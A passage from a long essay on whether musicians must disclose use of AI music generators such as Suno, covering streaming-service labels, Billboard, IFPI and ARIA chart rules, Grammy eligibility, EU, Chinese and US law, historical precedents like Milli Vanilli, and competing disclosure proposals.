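The re-recorded demo is the only use that requires no declaration anywhere. Joe Nichols could release "Say La V" without a label under any of these systems. The same is true of the songs that Nashville writers pitch with Suno demos, if they wrote the words and music themselves. The services ask about the content of the release, not how the song was pitched, so these writers aren't breaking or evading a rule.

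The rules are less clear for arrangements. If Kenny Chesney's guitarist imitates a sound generated by Suno, the recording contains only human playing. But if the band copies a generated riff note for note and the riff is material, the record company might need to declare it, because Apple's Composition tag covers "other compositional elements". The industry labels would not cover the riff, because a person played it.

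Small contributions would generally fall below Apple's threshold. The minor chord in the RealClearBooks essay and Swims's replaced word are obvious examples. Kid Rock's generated choir and orchestra are larger. They would probably qualify as "AI-Assisted" if he sang the lead and people played the main instruments, and Spotify would allow a credit for the choir. Whether they met Apple's threshold would depend on how much of each song they occupied and how his supplier interpreted "material".

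The most important uncertain case is the retro sample in hip-hop. If Young Guru's estimate is right and labels treat these loops as material, "Made With AI" should appear on more than half of new sample-based releases. A much smaller number wouldn't prove him wrong, because labels might decide that a loop isn't material or might not know where the producer got it.

A generated lead vocal is the easiest case to classify. Apple's rule covers it, and the industry proposal names it as an example of "AI-Generated" music. Tidal would apparently remove Tempchin's album, which he openly made with Suno, if the detector recognised it. But Tidal takes no action against generated compositions, so if a songwriter secretly took both words and melody from Suno and hired a band to record them, her music would stay on the service.

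### What a missing label means

A song without an AI label may contain no generated material, or too little to require a label. The supplier may also not have known about the material, or may have lied. Listeners see no label in any of these cases, and some will conclude that people made the song. Apple's phrase "none is assumed" may only describe how its software treats an empty field, but it would encourage the same conclusion.

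Listeners can learn little from a missing label, as an invented example shows. Suppose AI generated a material part of 300 out of 1,000 new songs, and suppliers declare 60 of these. Of the 940 songs without a label, 240 would still contain AI. A listener picking one of the 940 at random would have a 26 percent chance of choosing a song with AI, compared with 30 percent if no songs were labeled. To lower that chance to 5 percent, suppliers would have to declare about 263 of the 300 songs.

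The services have a reasonable case for not labelling these songs themselves. Tidal says it acts only on wholly generated recordings because detection technology is limited and it wants to avoid false positives. It intends to include substantially generated recordings as detectors improve. No audio detector can find a generated melody that a person sings, so the services have little choice but to ask artists.

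This justifies asking suppliers, but a missing declaration still doesn't show whether a track used AI. Tidal acknowledges on its support page that a track that is 99 percent generated may go unlabeled. Far more people will have seen the headlines about its ban on AI music, and from 9 December they may assume that everything left on Tidal is human-made. However, its rules allow a song whose words and melody came entirely from a generator, as long as people perform it.

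## Do charts, awards and the law require disclosure?

Streaming services will usually carry a song even if nobody has disclosed that AI was used to make it. Chart compilers and award bodies have more power over hit songwriters because they can refuse to count a song or take back a prize.

### How Billboard identifies AI songs

Two openly AI acts forced Billboard to deal with the question in autumn 2025. Xania Monet, whose lyrics Telisha Jones writes, reached No. 3 on Hot Gospel Songs and No. 20 on Hot R&B Songs, according to VICE's *At Least One AI Generated Artist Has Appeared on the Billboard Charts*. In November she became the first known AI artist on a Billboard radio chart, at No. 30 on Adult R&B Airplay.

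That same month, Breaking Rust's "Walk My Walk" topped the Country Digital Song Sales chart. Few people still buy downloads, so a song can top this chart with few sales. Saving Country Music's *AI Song Tops Billboard Chart* estimates that 3,000 to 4,000 are enough. At $1.29 each, somebody could buy that many for about $3,900 to $5,200. The site suspects that manipulation helped Breaking Rust, but offers no proof.

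Billboard's methods include checking an artist's official pages, running the song through Deezer's AI detector and asking the creators, according to One More Shot's *AI Artists Just Crashed the Billboard Charts*. That source is a blog, but Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules* confirms the use of Deezer's tool. These checks work well for an act like Monet but are much weaker against a professional who is hiding AI use. Fenix Flexin denied using AI for months while "RUBBERZ" was a hit, and he would presumably have told Billboard the same.

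People disagreed about what Billboard should do with the songs it identified. Willie Stiggers, who runs the Black Music Action Coalition, wanted AI acts removed from the charts that rank human artists. He also wanted labels like the "Parental Advisory" stickers on albums. Monet's manager, Romel Murphy, objected to exclusion. When the radio company iHeartMedia refused to play AI-generated music, he accused it of "gatekeeping" against an audience he put at 1.6 million a week, Saving Country Music reported.

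On 25 August 2026 Billboard committed to identifying the songs on its charts that use AI but did not adopt a rule excluding them, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Luminate launches AI music identification framework*. A song with an AI-generated lead vocal can therefore still top the Hot 100.

Luminate, which supplies Billboard's data, announced its own labels that day. Its software flags suspicious songs and artists, and audio matching then confirms or rejects each flag. Luminate concentrates on heavily streamed music from 2023 or later, so the checks should reach most new hits. But the "AI Generated" label covers only songs made entirely by AI. A separate "Human" label goes to artists Luminate has individually confirmed are not fully AI-generated. A star who released an AI-generated vocal could presumably receive it, since she is a real person. Luminate had not yet shown customers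 any of these labels, and it warned that a track without a label was not necessarily made by people.

### "Jacub" and the national charts

Sweden excluded an AI song from its official chart in January 2026. "Jag vet, du är inte min", by an artist called Jacub, had reached No. 1 on Spotify's Swedish Top 50 and No. 14 on its Norwegian one, according to Music Business Worldwide's *AI-created track blocked from Sweden's Official Charts*. The journalist Emanuel Karlsten then traced the song to Stellar, a Danish music publisher, and found that two of the credited rights holders worked in its AI department. According to RouteNote's *Sweden disqualifies partly AI-generated folk-pop song from official charts despite Spotify success*, Stellar confirmed that it had used AI for "Jacub's voice and parts of the music".

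IFPI's Swedish branch compiles the country's chart. Its chief executive, Ludvig Werner, said that a song that is "mainly AI-generated" has no right to be on the list. Stellar replied that human songwriters, producers and creators had made the song with a clear artistic vision, but Werner evidently didn't think human writing could make up for an artificial singer. MusicRadar's *It does not have the right to be on the top list* suggested that Stellar could have hired a human singer.

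Six months later IFPI extended the idea to other countries. Eleven record companies, including the three majors, proposed common rules on 29 July. The next day IFPI (2026) applied them to the charts it runs itself, which cover 28 countries in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia. IFPI is working on the same change with its national groups in 24 more countries, including Germany, France, South Korea and Sweden. The United States and the United Kingdom are on neither list.

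Under these rules, compilers must leave out a recording developed with generative AI if they have reason to believe that it fails any of six criteria. Three of them matter most for undeclared use:

- The generator must be properly authorised and lawful.
- The recording must be "substantially human made".
- Consumers must be able to see that AI was involved, in line with any applicable law or industry labelling standard.

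The last criterion gives some force to the otherwise voluntary labels that IFPI and others proposed in July, because a record company that leaves off an "AI-Assisted" label could now lose a chart position. However, chart compilers act only if they have a reason to be suspicious, so a song would keep its place if its AI use stayed hidden.

The first criterion could exclude much more than artificial singers. Suno has a licence from Warner, but Universal and Sony were still suing it in July, and the Munich court ruled against it the day after IFPI's announcement. If a compiler decided that Suno was not properly authorised, one backing vocal generated with it could disqualify an otherwise human record. The criterion covers any generator used to "develop" a recording, so, read literally, it might even apply to a band's re-recording of an AI demo. IFPI probably didn't intend that, since it wants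 to allow AI in the creative process.

### Australia's question on the form

The Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA) has explained its rule in the most detail. From the chart dated 31 August 2026, everyone who submits a release must answer a question about generative AI. ARIA (2026) says it will rely on this declaration to know whether a release used generative AI, and will ask for more information if somebody raises a credible concern.

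Under ARIA's rules, a generated lead vocal or key instrumental part makes a track ineligible, even if humans mix or edit it. Generated backing vocals and minor instruments are acceptable. ARIA disregards uses it considers negligible, such as AI mastering, AI drum machines and short AI samples in the background. A hip-hop producer could keep a faint two-second generated soul sample, but a generated loop that the whole song is built on may count as a key instrumental part. ARIA hasn't adopted IFPI's test of whether the generator is authorised, because AI licensing is still developing.

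The change followed scrutiny of Josh Fawaz's version of "Like a Prayer", which had reached No. 2 on ARIA's chart of Australian singles in May and spent 16 weeks on that chart. Fawaz later updated the credits to disclose AI-generated vocals and drums. ARIA then told CBC News that the track didn't meet the new requirements, "based on information provided by the artist", Music Business Worldwide reported.

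His case also shows how hard it is to draw the line. ARIA accepts a tool that materially changes a human performance, such as by translating a singer's words into another language. Another producer who had Suno polish his own singing, as Fawaz did in his video, could describe this as changing a performance and might stay on the chart.

ARIA can penalise a false answer. Its code requires suppliers to take reasonable care over accuracy and to avoid misleading conduct. If a track proves ineligible, ARIA can remove it from past charts and withdraw its gold or platinum certification, and the track can't win an ARIA Award. The record company can replace the generated parts with human performances and submit the new version, but the old version's chart history does not carry over.

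Steve Canfield argues in Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) that chart rules overlook songwriting. Since no detector can identify who wrote the words or melody, he thinks "substantially human made" requires compilers to judge something they cannot check.

This criticism of IFPI's wording is fair, because IFPI doesn't define the phrase. ARIA largely avoids the problem by borrowing the definitions from the July labels, which cover only the recording. As a result, a song with words and melody from Suno can apparently enter the Australian chart if people sing and play it, while a song that a person wrote alone cannot if the singer is generated.

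### What can win a Grammy?

The Grammys handle songwriting differently because they have separate prizes for writing and performing. Under the Recording Academy's *GRAMMY Awards Rules & Guidelines* (2026), only human creators can win, and a work with no human authorship is ineligible in every category. A work that contains some AI material can compete if the human contribution is relevant to the category and "meaningful and more than de minimis" (more than trivial).

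In a songwriting category, the Academy looks for human authorship of the "music and/or lyrics". A songwriter who wrote good lyrics and took the melody from Suno could apparently enter, and so could one who wrote both but used a generated singer. In a performance category, a human must have contributed meaningfully to the performance. Telisha Jones could in principle win a songwriting award for a Xania Monet song, but Monet couldn't win a performance award for singing it. If a band performed a song that Suno had written entirely, the singer could compete for her performance, but the song wouldn't be eligible for a songwriting award.

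Anyone who contributed only AI material can't share the award for that part. Suppose two people take credit for a song, but one supplied only an AI-generated chorus melody. If the Academy knew this, it could give the songwriting award to the other writer alone. It already treats samples similarly, since a song with a sample can win for songwriting but the sample's writers can't.

The AI rule tests authorship and doesn't require entrants to declare which tools they used. But according to Saving Country Music, the Academy asked everyone who entered the awards held in early 2026 whether AI was involved in making the music. The Academy can demand any further details it thinks necessary and disqualify an entry for incorrect or incomplete information, and it has sole discretion over eligibility. A songwriter can leave Suno out of her interviews, but she could lose her nomination if she leaves it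 out of an entry form that asks about AI.

The Academy can also revoke an award if it later finds that an entry broke its rules. In 1990, it revoked Milli Vanilli's award for Best New Artist after learning that the pop duo hadn't sung on their album. Final voting for the next Grammys runs from 10 December 2026 to 7 January 2027. For the first time, writers of new material on winning albums in most genre categories will also receive statuettes, so more people could lose an award.

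The Grammys have required winners to be human since the 2024 awards (*Recording Academy CEO Harvey Mason jr Discusses 2024 GRAMMYs New Rules Guidelines*). Harvey Mason Jr. has since said that he wants to stand up for human creators but also realises "that this technology is here", according to Saving Country Music's *What These New Fake Miranda Lambert, Chris Stapleton Songs Say About AI* (2026). The rule reflects both views, and it would exclude very few of the professionals who told reporters about their Suno demos.

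### Europe's two duties

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act places separate duties on companies that provide AI generators and on people who use them professionally. A provider such as Suno must mark its output, including audio, as artificial in a form that software can detect, as far as is technically feasible. This duty does not apply to tools that only assist with standard editing, so a program that removes hiss should be exempt.

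Professional users have a narrower duty, which is to disclose deepfakes. The Act defines a deepfake as generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. If the deepfake is part of an evidently artistic or creative work, they need only disclose that it exists, in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A line in a song's credits would probably be enough.

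Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026, but amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May gave generators already on the market by that date until 2 December to start marking their output. The extension did not apply to users' duty to disclose deepfakes. Violating either duty can bring a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

A songwriter who hides AI help usually doesn't break this law. If a band re-records her demo, the release contains no generated audio. Lyrics written with AI don't have to be disclosed either, because the Act's separate rule on AI-written text covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The voice of an invented Suno singer isn't a deepfake unless it resembles a real person's, even if it fools listeners. The Act's definition of a deepfake is broad enough for a regulator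 to argue otherwise, and courts have had only a few months to consider it.

A singer who clones her own voice is more likely to break the law than one who uses an invented voice. Teddy Swims described using an AI copy of his voice to replace a word. That copy resembles an existing person and is meant to sound authentic, and the definition has no exception for people who consent. A court might consider one word too trivial to matter, but a whole lead vocal made with Suno's voice feature would be harder to dismiss, even if the singer owned the voice and liked the result.

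### China and the United States

China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, cover much more ordinary music. They apply to AI-generated text, images, audio and video, whether or not the result resembles a real person. AI services that generate content must add a hidden label to the file's metadata. In many cases they must also add a label that people can notice, which for audio can be a spoken notice or a distinctive sound. People who publish AI-generated content online must declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove or conceal the labels.

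A producer who released an AI-generated backing vocal on a Chinese service without declaring it would probably break China's rules, although the same vocal would be lawful in Europe. Chinese platforms must also check the metadata and warn users about content they suspect is AI-generated. It is less clear how the rules apply when a person sings generated lyrics, because only the lyrics came from software.

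No US federal law requires musicians to tell the public when they use AI. The NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress, would give people rights over digital copies of their voices and appearance. It mainly concerns permission, so it wouldn't require a songwriter to disclose that a singer is invented. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, similarly protects people's voices from unauthorised imitation.

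California's AI Transparency Act resembles the first of Europe's duties. Since August 2026 it has required providers of large generators to put hidden disclosures in the images, video and audio they create. Songwriters who use these generators still don't have to disclose it under the act. New York requires advertisers to disclose artificial performers in some advertisements but exempts audio advertisements, so a radio jingle with a generated singer needs no disclosure.

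### A false claim is different from silence

A musician who has no duty to disclose AI use can still face legal action for lying about it. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against commercial claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. US state consumer laws and EU law contain similar prohibitions. A label that sold an album as containing "no AI" when the lead vocals came from Suno would be making a false statement of fact about the product. The experiments in which people offered less for a song after learning that AI had made it would help show that the claim mattered to buyers.

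Vera Serova, a fan of Michael Jackson, sued Sony Music and Jackson's estate under California consumer law, alleging that an impersonator had sung three songs on the album *Michael*, whose cover attributed the vocals to Jackson. In 2022 California's Supreme Court ruled that Sony's promotional statements about the singer were commercial speech, so consumer law could apply to them. The court did not decide who had sung. Claiming that a human sang an AI-generated vocal would raise much the same issue.

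Suing a label for not disclosing AI use is harder than suing it for a false statement. The omission usually has to make something the label did say misleading, such as a drummer's credit on a song with generated drums. Listeners would also struggle to show much financial harm, because a streaming subscription costs the same whether or not they play the song. Buyers of Milli Vanilli's album got partial refunds through a settlement, but they had paid for that particular record.

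### May a hitmaker stay silent?

The table covers cases where nobody makes a false claim and no generated voice resembles a real person. "Yes" means a hitmaker can keep AI use private without breaking the rule or losing eligibility.

| Use of the generator | Billboard | ARIA charts | Grammys | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo that musicians re-record | Yes | Probably | Yes, unless the Academy asks | Yes |
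| Generated retro sample | Yes | Only if short and in the background | Yes, unless the Academy asks | Probably |
| Generated vocals or instruments in the release | Yes | No, and a lead vocal is ineligible even if declared | Only if the human part suits the category, and unless the Academy asks | Probably |
| Help with lyrics or melody, performed by people | Yes | Probably | For songwriting, only if a person wrote a meaningful part, and unless the Academy asks | Yes |

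US law doesn't require anyone to tell the public about the AI use in any of the four cases, but a songwriter who registers her copyright must disclose generated material that is more than trivial. In China, staying silent is reasonably safe only for the re-recorded demo, and only if a person wrote the song. On IFPI's own charts, a song with a generated sample or backing vocal could also be ineligible because of the generator used, even if the record company labelled the song correctly.

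## Should AI use be disclosed, and where should the line be drawn?

In the United States and Europe, a songwriter can usually hide her use of an AI generator from the public without breaking the law. People who think she should disclose it anyway appeal to listeners' freedom to choose, fair royalties, honest credit and trust. These arguments don't all support the same kind of disclosure.

### Choice, royalties, credit and trust

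Jason Grishkoff, the founder of SubmitHub, said in a statement carried by MusicRadar in August 2026 that people "should be able to decide for themselves" whether to engage with AI-generated music. He assumes that some listeners care how a song was made even when they can't hear the difference, and surveys suggest that many do. They don't have to justify this, just as a vegetarian doesn't have to justify asking about gelatine she can't taste. But the label has to give them the information they want. Someone who objects to artificial singers learns little from a label that also applies to songs where only the tambourine was generated.

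Grishkoff has since gone beyond disclosure. SubmitHub now blocks submissions that its detector rates as at least 85 percent likely to be AI, which made up about 11 percent of uploads in the month before the rule. Curators had approved 16 percent of these submissions, compared with 31 percent of the others, so some curators still wanted the music, though some may not have known it was probably AI. Grishkoff's main reason for the block is that Spotify has stopped recommending "AI Personas" by default, and he doesn't want to sell promotion that probably won't work. He also calls a future of machine-generated music "terrifying", which is an objection to the music itself, even if it is labeled.

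Ari Herstand argues that AI-generated songs shouldn't take royalties from human-made ones. Most streaming services pool subscribers' money and divide it according to each song's share of all streams, so every song competes with every other. His argument depends on AI songs taking enough money to matter. On Deezer, fully AI-generated tracks get 1 to 3 percent of streams, so a service that paid for all of those streams would give them $10,000 to $30,000 of every $1 million.

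The royalty argument is weak against a hit songwriter, because a hit with an AI-generated bass line takes the same share of the royalty pool as one with a hired bassist. The bassist loses a fee, but an AI label on the song would help him only if it put off enough listeners to make producers hire people again.

In IFPI's announcement of the July labels, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of the performers' union SAG-AFTRA said that performers deserve a marketplace that "recognizes, values, and protects human creativity". This argument about credit assumes that hidden AI use takes recognition away from somebody who earned it. The singer Martha Wash clearly lost recognition she had earned around 1990, when other women mimed her vocals in the videos for hits by Black Box and C+C Music Factory. She sued and eventually got credit.

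An AI-generated track has no uncredited performer like Wash, unless one counts the musicians whose recordings trained the generator, and nobody can tell which of them influenced a particular track. Hidden AI use mainly takes recognition away from musicians who still play. A drummer's credit means less if listeners suspect that the drums on most records are generated. Hidden use can also earn a producer undeserved praise for a string arrangement that Suno generated.

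Ian Harrison, who runs the independent labels' association A2IM, argues that the bond between artists and fans depends on trust. In Hypebot's *Who Actually Made This?* (2026), John Lister of the music app Rap Fame writes that rap has always been about the relationship between artist and listener, and that his users want musicians to tell them what they are hearing. The argument from trust assumes that fans take a song as a personal statement and that the artist encourages them to. This is often true of rappers and singer-songwriters, but less so of someone who makes dance tracks for clubs.

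Fans also have reasons other than AI to be suspicious. NPR's *Is 2026 the fakest year in music?* (2026) describes a marketing agency, Chaotic Good Projects, whose founders said in March that they created fake fan accounts to promote artists. Powers (2026), in *Very chaotic, not at all good*, calls "Is it real?" the most pressing question in music this year. Fake fans don't excuse hiding AI use, but AI labels wouldn't expose them, so labels alone probably can't restore much trust.

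### What pop has hidden before

The most common argument against disclosure is that musicians have always used tools and helpers without announcing them. In February 2026 Spotify's co-chief executive, Gustav Söderström, listed AI alongside the electric guitar and the synthesiser and said Spotify shouldn't decide which tools artists may use. But according to SubmitHub, he added that Spotify should help listeners understand which tools an artist used. He was therefore arguing against a ban on AI, and he accepts disclosure.

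Dr. Dre has similarly compared resistance to AI with resistance to drum machines. Lister replies that the machines Dre used still relied on a person's creativity, while AI makes the human contribution optional. That description of AI also partly fits the player piano. Scientific American's *AI music is booming, and the player piano saw it coming* describes how rolls of punched paper let families hear ragtime at home even if none of them could play. A 1909 advertisement promised music "without the least preparatory study". But anyone in the room could see that nobody was touching the keys, so the player piano is a precedent for automating music but not for concealing the automation.

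The recording studio offers better precedents for secrecy. Only one member of the Byrds played an instrument on their 1965 hit "Mr. Tambourine Man". Uncredited session musicians played the other instruments, and few fans seem to have minded when they found out. The Monkees got into more trouble in 1967 over the session players on their early records, because their television show presented them as a working band. They then played most of the instruments on their third album, which still reached No. 1.

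Ghostwriting causes outrage mainly in rap. Country fans expect singers to perform other people's songs, and the credits list the writers. In 2015 the rapper Meek Mill accused Drake of not writing his own verses, and leaked recordings featured another writer, Quentin Miller, performing early versions of Drake's songs. Miller was already in the album's writing credits, but fans were upset because they expected a rapper to write his own words. Drake remained one of the world's most popular musicians.

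People have argued more about the sound of pitch correction than about its secret use. One of the producers of Cher's "Believe" (1998) told a magazine that the robotic effect on her voice came from a vocoder, when it was Auto-Tune. The producers wanted to keep their technique secret, but nobody doubted that Cher was singing. The A.V. Club's *The only thing worse than bad AI music is good AI music* dates the hand-wringing about Auto-Tune to the rapper T-Pain's 2005 debut, on which the effect was obvious. Producers also use pitch correction so lightly that listeners can't hear it, and credits seldom mention it.

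Objections to sampling came mainly from the owners of the old records. In 1991 a US court stopped sales of a Biz Markie album because he had sampled a Gilbert O'Sullivan song without permission. Labels then began clearing samples routinely, and as a by-product of this dispute over money, listeners can now usually find the original songwriters in the credits.

Milli Vanilli caused by far the greatest outrage. The producer Frank Farian recorded other singers and had two dancers, Rob Pilatus and Fab Morvan, pose as the performers. One of the singers, Charles Shaw, told a reporter about this in December 1989 but then withdrew the claim, and Farian later said he had paid Shaw $155,000 to settle. The duo won their Grammy two months after Shaw spoke. When Farian confessed in November 1990, the label dropped them, and customers filed at least 26 class actions. About 10 million buyers could claim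 a refund, but a former executive at the label estimated that only around 50 did. The low number doesn't show that the other buyers were happy, since a refund was worth a few dollars at most.

Farian defended himself by saying that the Monkees and others hadn't sung on their own records either. He was wrong about the Monkees, who sang their hits even when they didn't play on them. That difference helps explain the reactions, because fans were angriest when an artist had publicly taken credit for what they admired him for, which was singing in Milli Vanilli's case and writing in Drake's. This isn't a complete explanation, since the frontman of Farian's earlier group Boney M. also mimed to Farian's voice without a comparable scandal. Milli Vanilli's Grammy and many interviews probably made the lie seem worse.

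By this standard, a generated bass line is like an uncredited session player, and a generated lead vocal that a star passes off as her own is like Milli Vanilli. A rapper who takes his verses from a chatbot would face the same accusation as Drake. Lauren Christy's AI demo is most like an ordinary demo sung by a hired singer, whom the public never hears about.

The comparison has limits, because session players were paid and could turn down the job. It supports not telling listeners about minor generated parts, but it doesn't address musicians' objections to losing that work or to how companies trained the generators. Public anger is also an imperfect test of right and wrong, since people enjoyed dancing to Martha Wash's voice while somebody else took the credit.

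### What disclosure costs honest artists

Another objection is that a label stigmatises artists who use AI only a little. The AI Musicpreneur, a newsletter, argues that disclosure rules will group producers who use AI for mastering or vocal tuning with people who release whatever a prompt gives them. The July labels partly solve this, because purely assistive AI needs no label and "AI-Assisted" is separate from "AI-Generated". But a singer with one generated choir would still have to display an AI icon, and some listeners might not notice which one. The newsletter also points out that the available figures on how badly AI tracks perform cover only fully generated ones. Nobody yet knows how much an "AI-Assisted" label would hurt a popular singer.

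The podcast AI Music Revolution objects that the burden of disclosure falls on musicians "with the least power to push back", while the artists who use AI most are the least likely to have to disclose it. It gives no figures for the second claim. But independent musicians face detectors and upload forms alone, while a star has a label and lawyers to argue over whether an AI-generated part must be disclosed.

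Songwriters who read about the rapper Tyga and Fenix Flexin would have little reason to disclose their own AI use. After Tyga talked openly about using AI on *$tarface*, the music site Pitchfork gave the album 0.0 out of 10, its first zero in 20 years, according to Hypebot. Fenix Flexin spent months denying that he had used AI and had one of the biggest songs of the summer. Two cases prove little, and the critics had other complaints about Tyga's music, since Pitchfork had given his previous two albums an average of only 3.6.

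Supporters of disclosure can reply that this is a reason to keep asking and to punish false denials, as the Australian charts can. That is a good answer where somebody has a real chance of discovering a lie, as with a generated lead vocal. Lies about AI demos that musicians have re-recorded are much harder to discover, so a duty to disclose those demos to the public would mostly expose the people honest enough to comply.

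### Four possible lines

Critics also argue that no threshold will last. The law firm Venable (2026) notes that a stem separator, a lyric brainstorming tool and a clone of a living singer's voice all involve AI but raise very different questions of rights and permission. Jeffrey Anthony, a former session drummer, adds that some mastering plugins sold for over a decade use processes that companies now market as AI. A rule against "AI" could therefore start to cover a record because a company changed how it markets a plugin used on it.

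Grishkoff expects to change SubmitHub's 85 percent cut-off, and he treats a lower score on a hybrid track as a sign that people were involved. But the score is only a likelihood, so a lower one may just mean that the detector's result is less certain.

Hard cases don't make every line useless, however. A good line would leave few cases in doubt and tell people something they care about.

Two of Rolling Stone's examples are useful test cases. The first is Christy's demo, assuming the star re-recorded it with a band. The Decoder does not make clear who or what wrote the melody, so the table covers both possibilities. The second is a generated soul sample that repeats under a human rapper. The Los Angeles producer Yannick "Thurz" Koffi openly works this way, and told Scientific American that he and his collaborators use Suno to make snippets in the styles of different eras.

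| What must be disclosed | Christy's demo, re-recorded | Generated soul sample |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI use | Yes | Yes |
| A material portion made by AI | Only if AI wrote the melody | Depends on how prominent it is |
| Generated audio in the release | No, even if AI wrote the melody | Yes, however short |
| A generated voice or AI authorship | Only if AI wrote the melody | Yes if it has singing or a distinct tune, otherwise no |

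Michigan Public (2025) contrasts the Beatles' "Now and Then", for which AI helped restore John Lennon's old vocal, with The Velvet Sundown, an AI act that it calls "full-blown deception". If any AI use had to be disclosed, both would carry the same label. Since most of the professionals in Sonarworks' survey use some AI, the label would also appear on most new records, and listeners would soon learn to ignore it.

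A "material portion" rule, like Apple's, excludes trivial cases. It also covers the composition, so it would apply to Christy's song if Suno wrote the tune. The rule is weaker for the soul sample, because honest labels could disagree about whether it counts as material.

A rule requiring disclosure of generated audio is the easiest to enforce, since audio is the only thing a detector can examine. It would also cover the soul sample without arguing over how important the sample is. But it would produce odd results. A songwriter who left one generated tambourine in her record would have to disclose it, while another who took a whole melody from Suno and had a band play it would not.

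The last rule, covering voices and authorship, comes closest to what has angered fans. It also fits Luminate's finding that listeners are more uncomfortable with AI voices and lyrics than with AI instrumentals. Australia's charts already use a version of this rule. According to PBS's *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts*, ARIA allows AI-assisted tracks only if "humans wrote the song and performed the lead vocal" and the primary instruments. That wording is stricter than the July labels, which don't cover songwriting. If ARIA enforces it literally, a song written by Suno couldn't chart in Australia even if a human band performed it.

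Under this rule, whether the soul sample needs disclosure depends on what is in it. The writers of a real sampled song normally share in the new composition, so a generated loop with a distinct tune effectively makes the generator a co-writer and would need disclosure. A generated drum pattern would not, and neither would an entire generated band behind a human singer. Session musicians would find that hard to accept, because they would lose the work.

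A rule about voices and authorship still seems best for a public label. It would require disclosure of the uses most likely to change how fans understand a song, and it would exempt most AI demos. The authorship part would depend on people's honesty, since no one can hear who wrote a tune. Co-writers, record labels and publishers need to know more than the public, including whether drums and guitar riffs were generated, because they are buying, sharing or licensing rights that may not exist.

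### Certifying human-made music

An alternative is to label human-made music. Queen similarly promised "No Synthesizers!" on their albums in the 1970s, when many rock fans thought of synthesisers as cheating, but the band began using them on *The Game* in 1980. Musicians have a reason to use a human-made label because they hope to gain from it, whereas an AI label relies on people who expect to lose by it. But anyone can falsely claim that their music is human-made.

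In an article for Hypebot, Cynthia Zhu suggested adding a "human-first" checkbox to distributors' upload forms. A false answer would break the artist's contract, and Zhu thought enforcement would cost distributors almost nothing extra. Anthony argues in *'Human-First' Needs More Than Just a Checkbox* that it would cost more, because a distributor that accuses a customer of lying and removes her music needs investigators, rules of evidence and an appeals process, and may end up in court. Meanwhile, the customer can take her music to a competitor that doesn't check.

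Anthony's own solution is the Certificate of Embodied Production, for recordings made without generative AI, pitch correction or grid correction (moving notes exactly onto the beat). A trained analyst reviews every recording, and the scheme has a public registry and a procedure for withdrawing certificates. Anthony founded the institute that runs the scheme, so he has an interest in its success. The certificate's registration as a US certification mark was still pending when he wrote.

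The ban on correction follows from his theory that all three processes take authority over a performance away from the musician. Fans who only want to avoid AI would find the certificate too strict. A singer who wrote her own song and performed it with a human band couldn't get it if her producer corrected one flat note. Fans could therefore infer almost nothing about AI use from a missing certificate. Anthony also accepts the musicians' word for anything his analysts can't establish from the audio, so a determined liar might still get through. Lying is still riskier under his review process than with a checkbox.

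### Keeping session files as proof

Musicians can also keep evidence of how they made a song and show it only if someone asks. In Hypebot's *AI Music Disputes Need More Than a Label* (2026), Michael T. Neely, who runs a music conference, advises independent artists to save original vocal takes, project files and dated demos. He also suggests a simple version log, which might record that version 1 was a human demo, version 2 had an AI-assisted arrangement, and version 3 added a generated backing vocal.

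This would suit many of the professionals who now say nothing. A songwriter could show the log to her publisher or a co-writer without telling her fans. The log would also help if she had to prove to the U.S. Copyright Office or a court which parts she wrote. Artists could also use such records to challenge an exclusion from ARIA's charts, which DW reports they can do with evidence that their recording meets the rules.

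But the songwriter writes the log herself and can leave things out. Neely recommends learning from Content Credentials, a technical standard for recording a file's origin and edits so that later tampering shows. Such a record still wouldn't reveal that a singer had learned a melody from Suno before she pressed "record". Flexin, too, showed people a recording session while he was denying that he had used AI.

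### Credits by role

Detailed credits avoid having to label a whole song "AI" or "human". They could list the singer and bassist by name and the choir as generated by software. Listeners who care could look this up, and the singer wouldn't get a warning label because of a choir someone else added. Spotify's AI Credits already work roughly like this, though only when software fills a whole role.

Some musicians have proudly credited software. In *When the Studio Lets the Algorithm In*, Hayward (2026) describes *s_traits*, a 2014 album that the composers John Supko and Bill Seaman presented as the product of "two human, one artificial" minds. Supko wrote the software, and the two men fed it nearly 110 hours of audio they had recorded or composed themselves. They then went through hundreds of drafts it generated and developed 26 into finished tracks.

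Their credit let listeners know about years of work, and no other musician could complain that the software had been trained on his records. A hitmaker's admission that she had typed a request into Suno would be much less impressive. Credits by role would make disclosure more accurate and perhaps a little less damaging, but they still wouldn't give her a reason to volunteer it.

### Paying generated music less

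Herstand wants every streaming service to label wholly generated music and pay nothing for it. If a detector flags a human recording by mistake, the artist could respond with stems, a screen recording of the session or a video of the singer. He also wants services to require such proof when artists upload their music, and says providing it "ain't hard" for anyone who has made a record.

Asking for proof after a track is flagged is a reasonable safeguard if the service asks for more than stems. Checking proof for every upload would take a huge amount of work. In April, Deezer was receiving about 95,000 tracks a day that it didn't classify as fully AI-generated. If checking each one took ten minutes, Deezer would need about 2,000 people working full time. Automatic checks could reduce that number, but musicians would still have to start filming their sessions.

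Herstand's proposal also creates a sharp boundary. Suppose a wholly generated track would earn $10,000 under the present rules. It would earn nothing under his, but if the uploader recorded one real vocal over it, it would no longer be wholly generated and might earn the full $10,000. Some uploaders would surely add a token human part or hide the AI better, so he is too optimistic to say the problem would disappear "overnight". His rule would hardly affect professionals, because a hit with a human singer and a generated band would still earn the full amount. A service could reduce payments in proportion to the AI in each track, but detectors can't yet measure that reliably.

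Herstand's other idea, user-centric payment, would avoid these problems by sending each subscriber's money only to the artists that subscriber plays. For example, a fan and a bot might each have a $10 subscription to a service that takes no cut. The fan plays one singer 10 times, and the bot plays its owner's generated tracks 990 times. If the service pools the money, each stream earns 2 cents, so the singer gets 20 cents and the bot's owner gets $19.80. If the service pays by user, the singer gets the fan's whole $10, and the bot's owner only gets back the $10 he spent.

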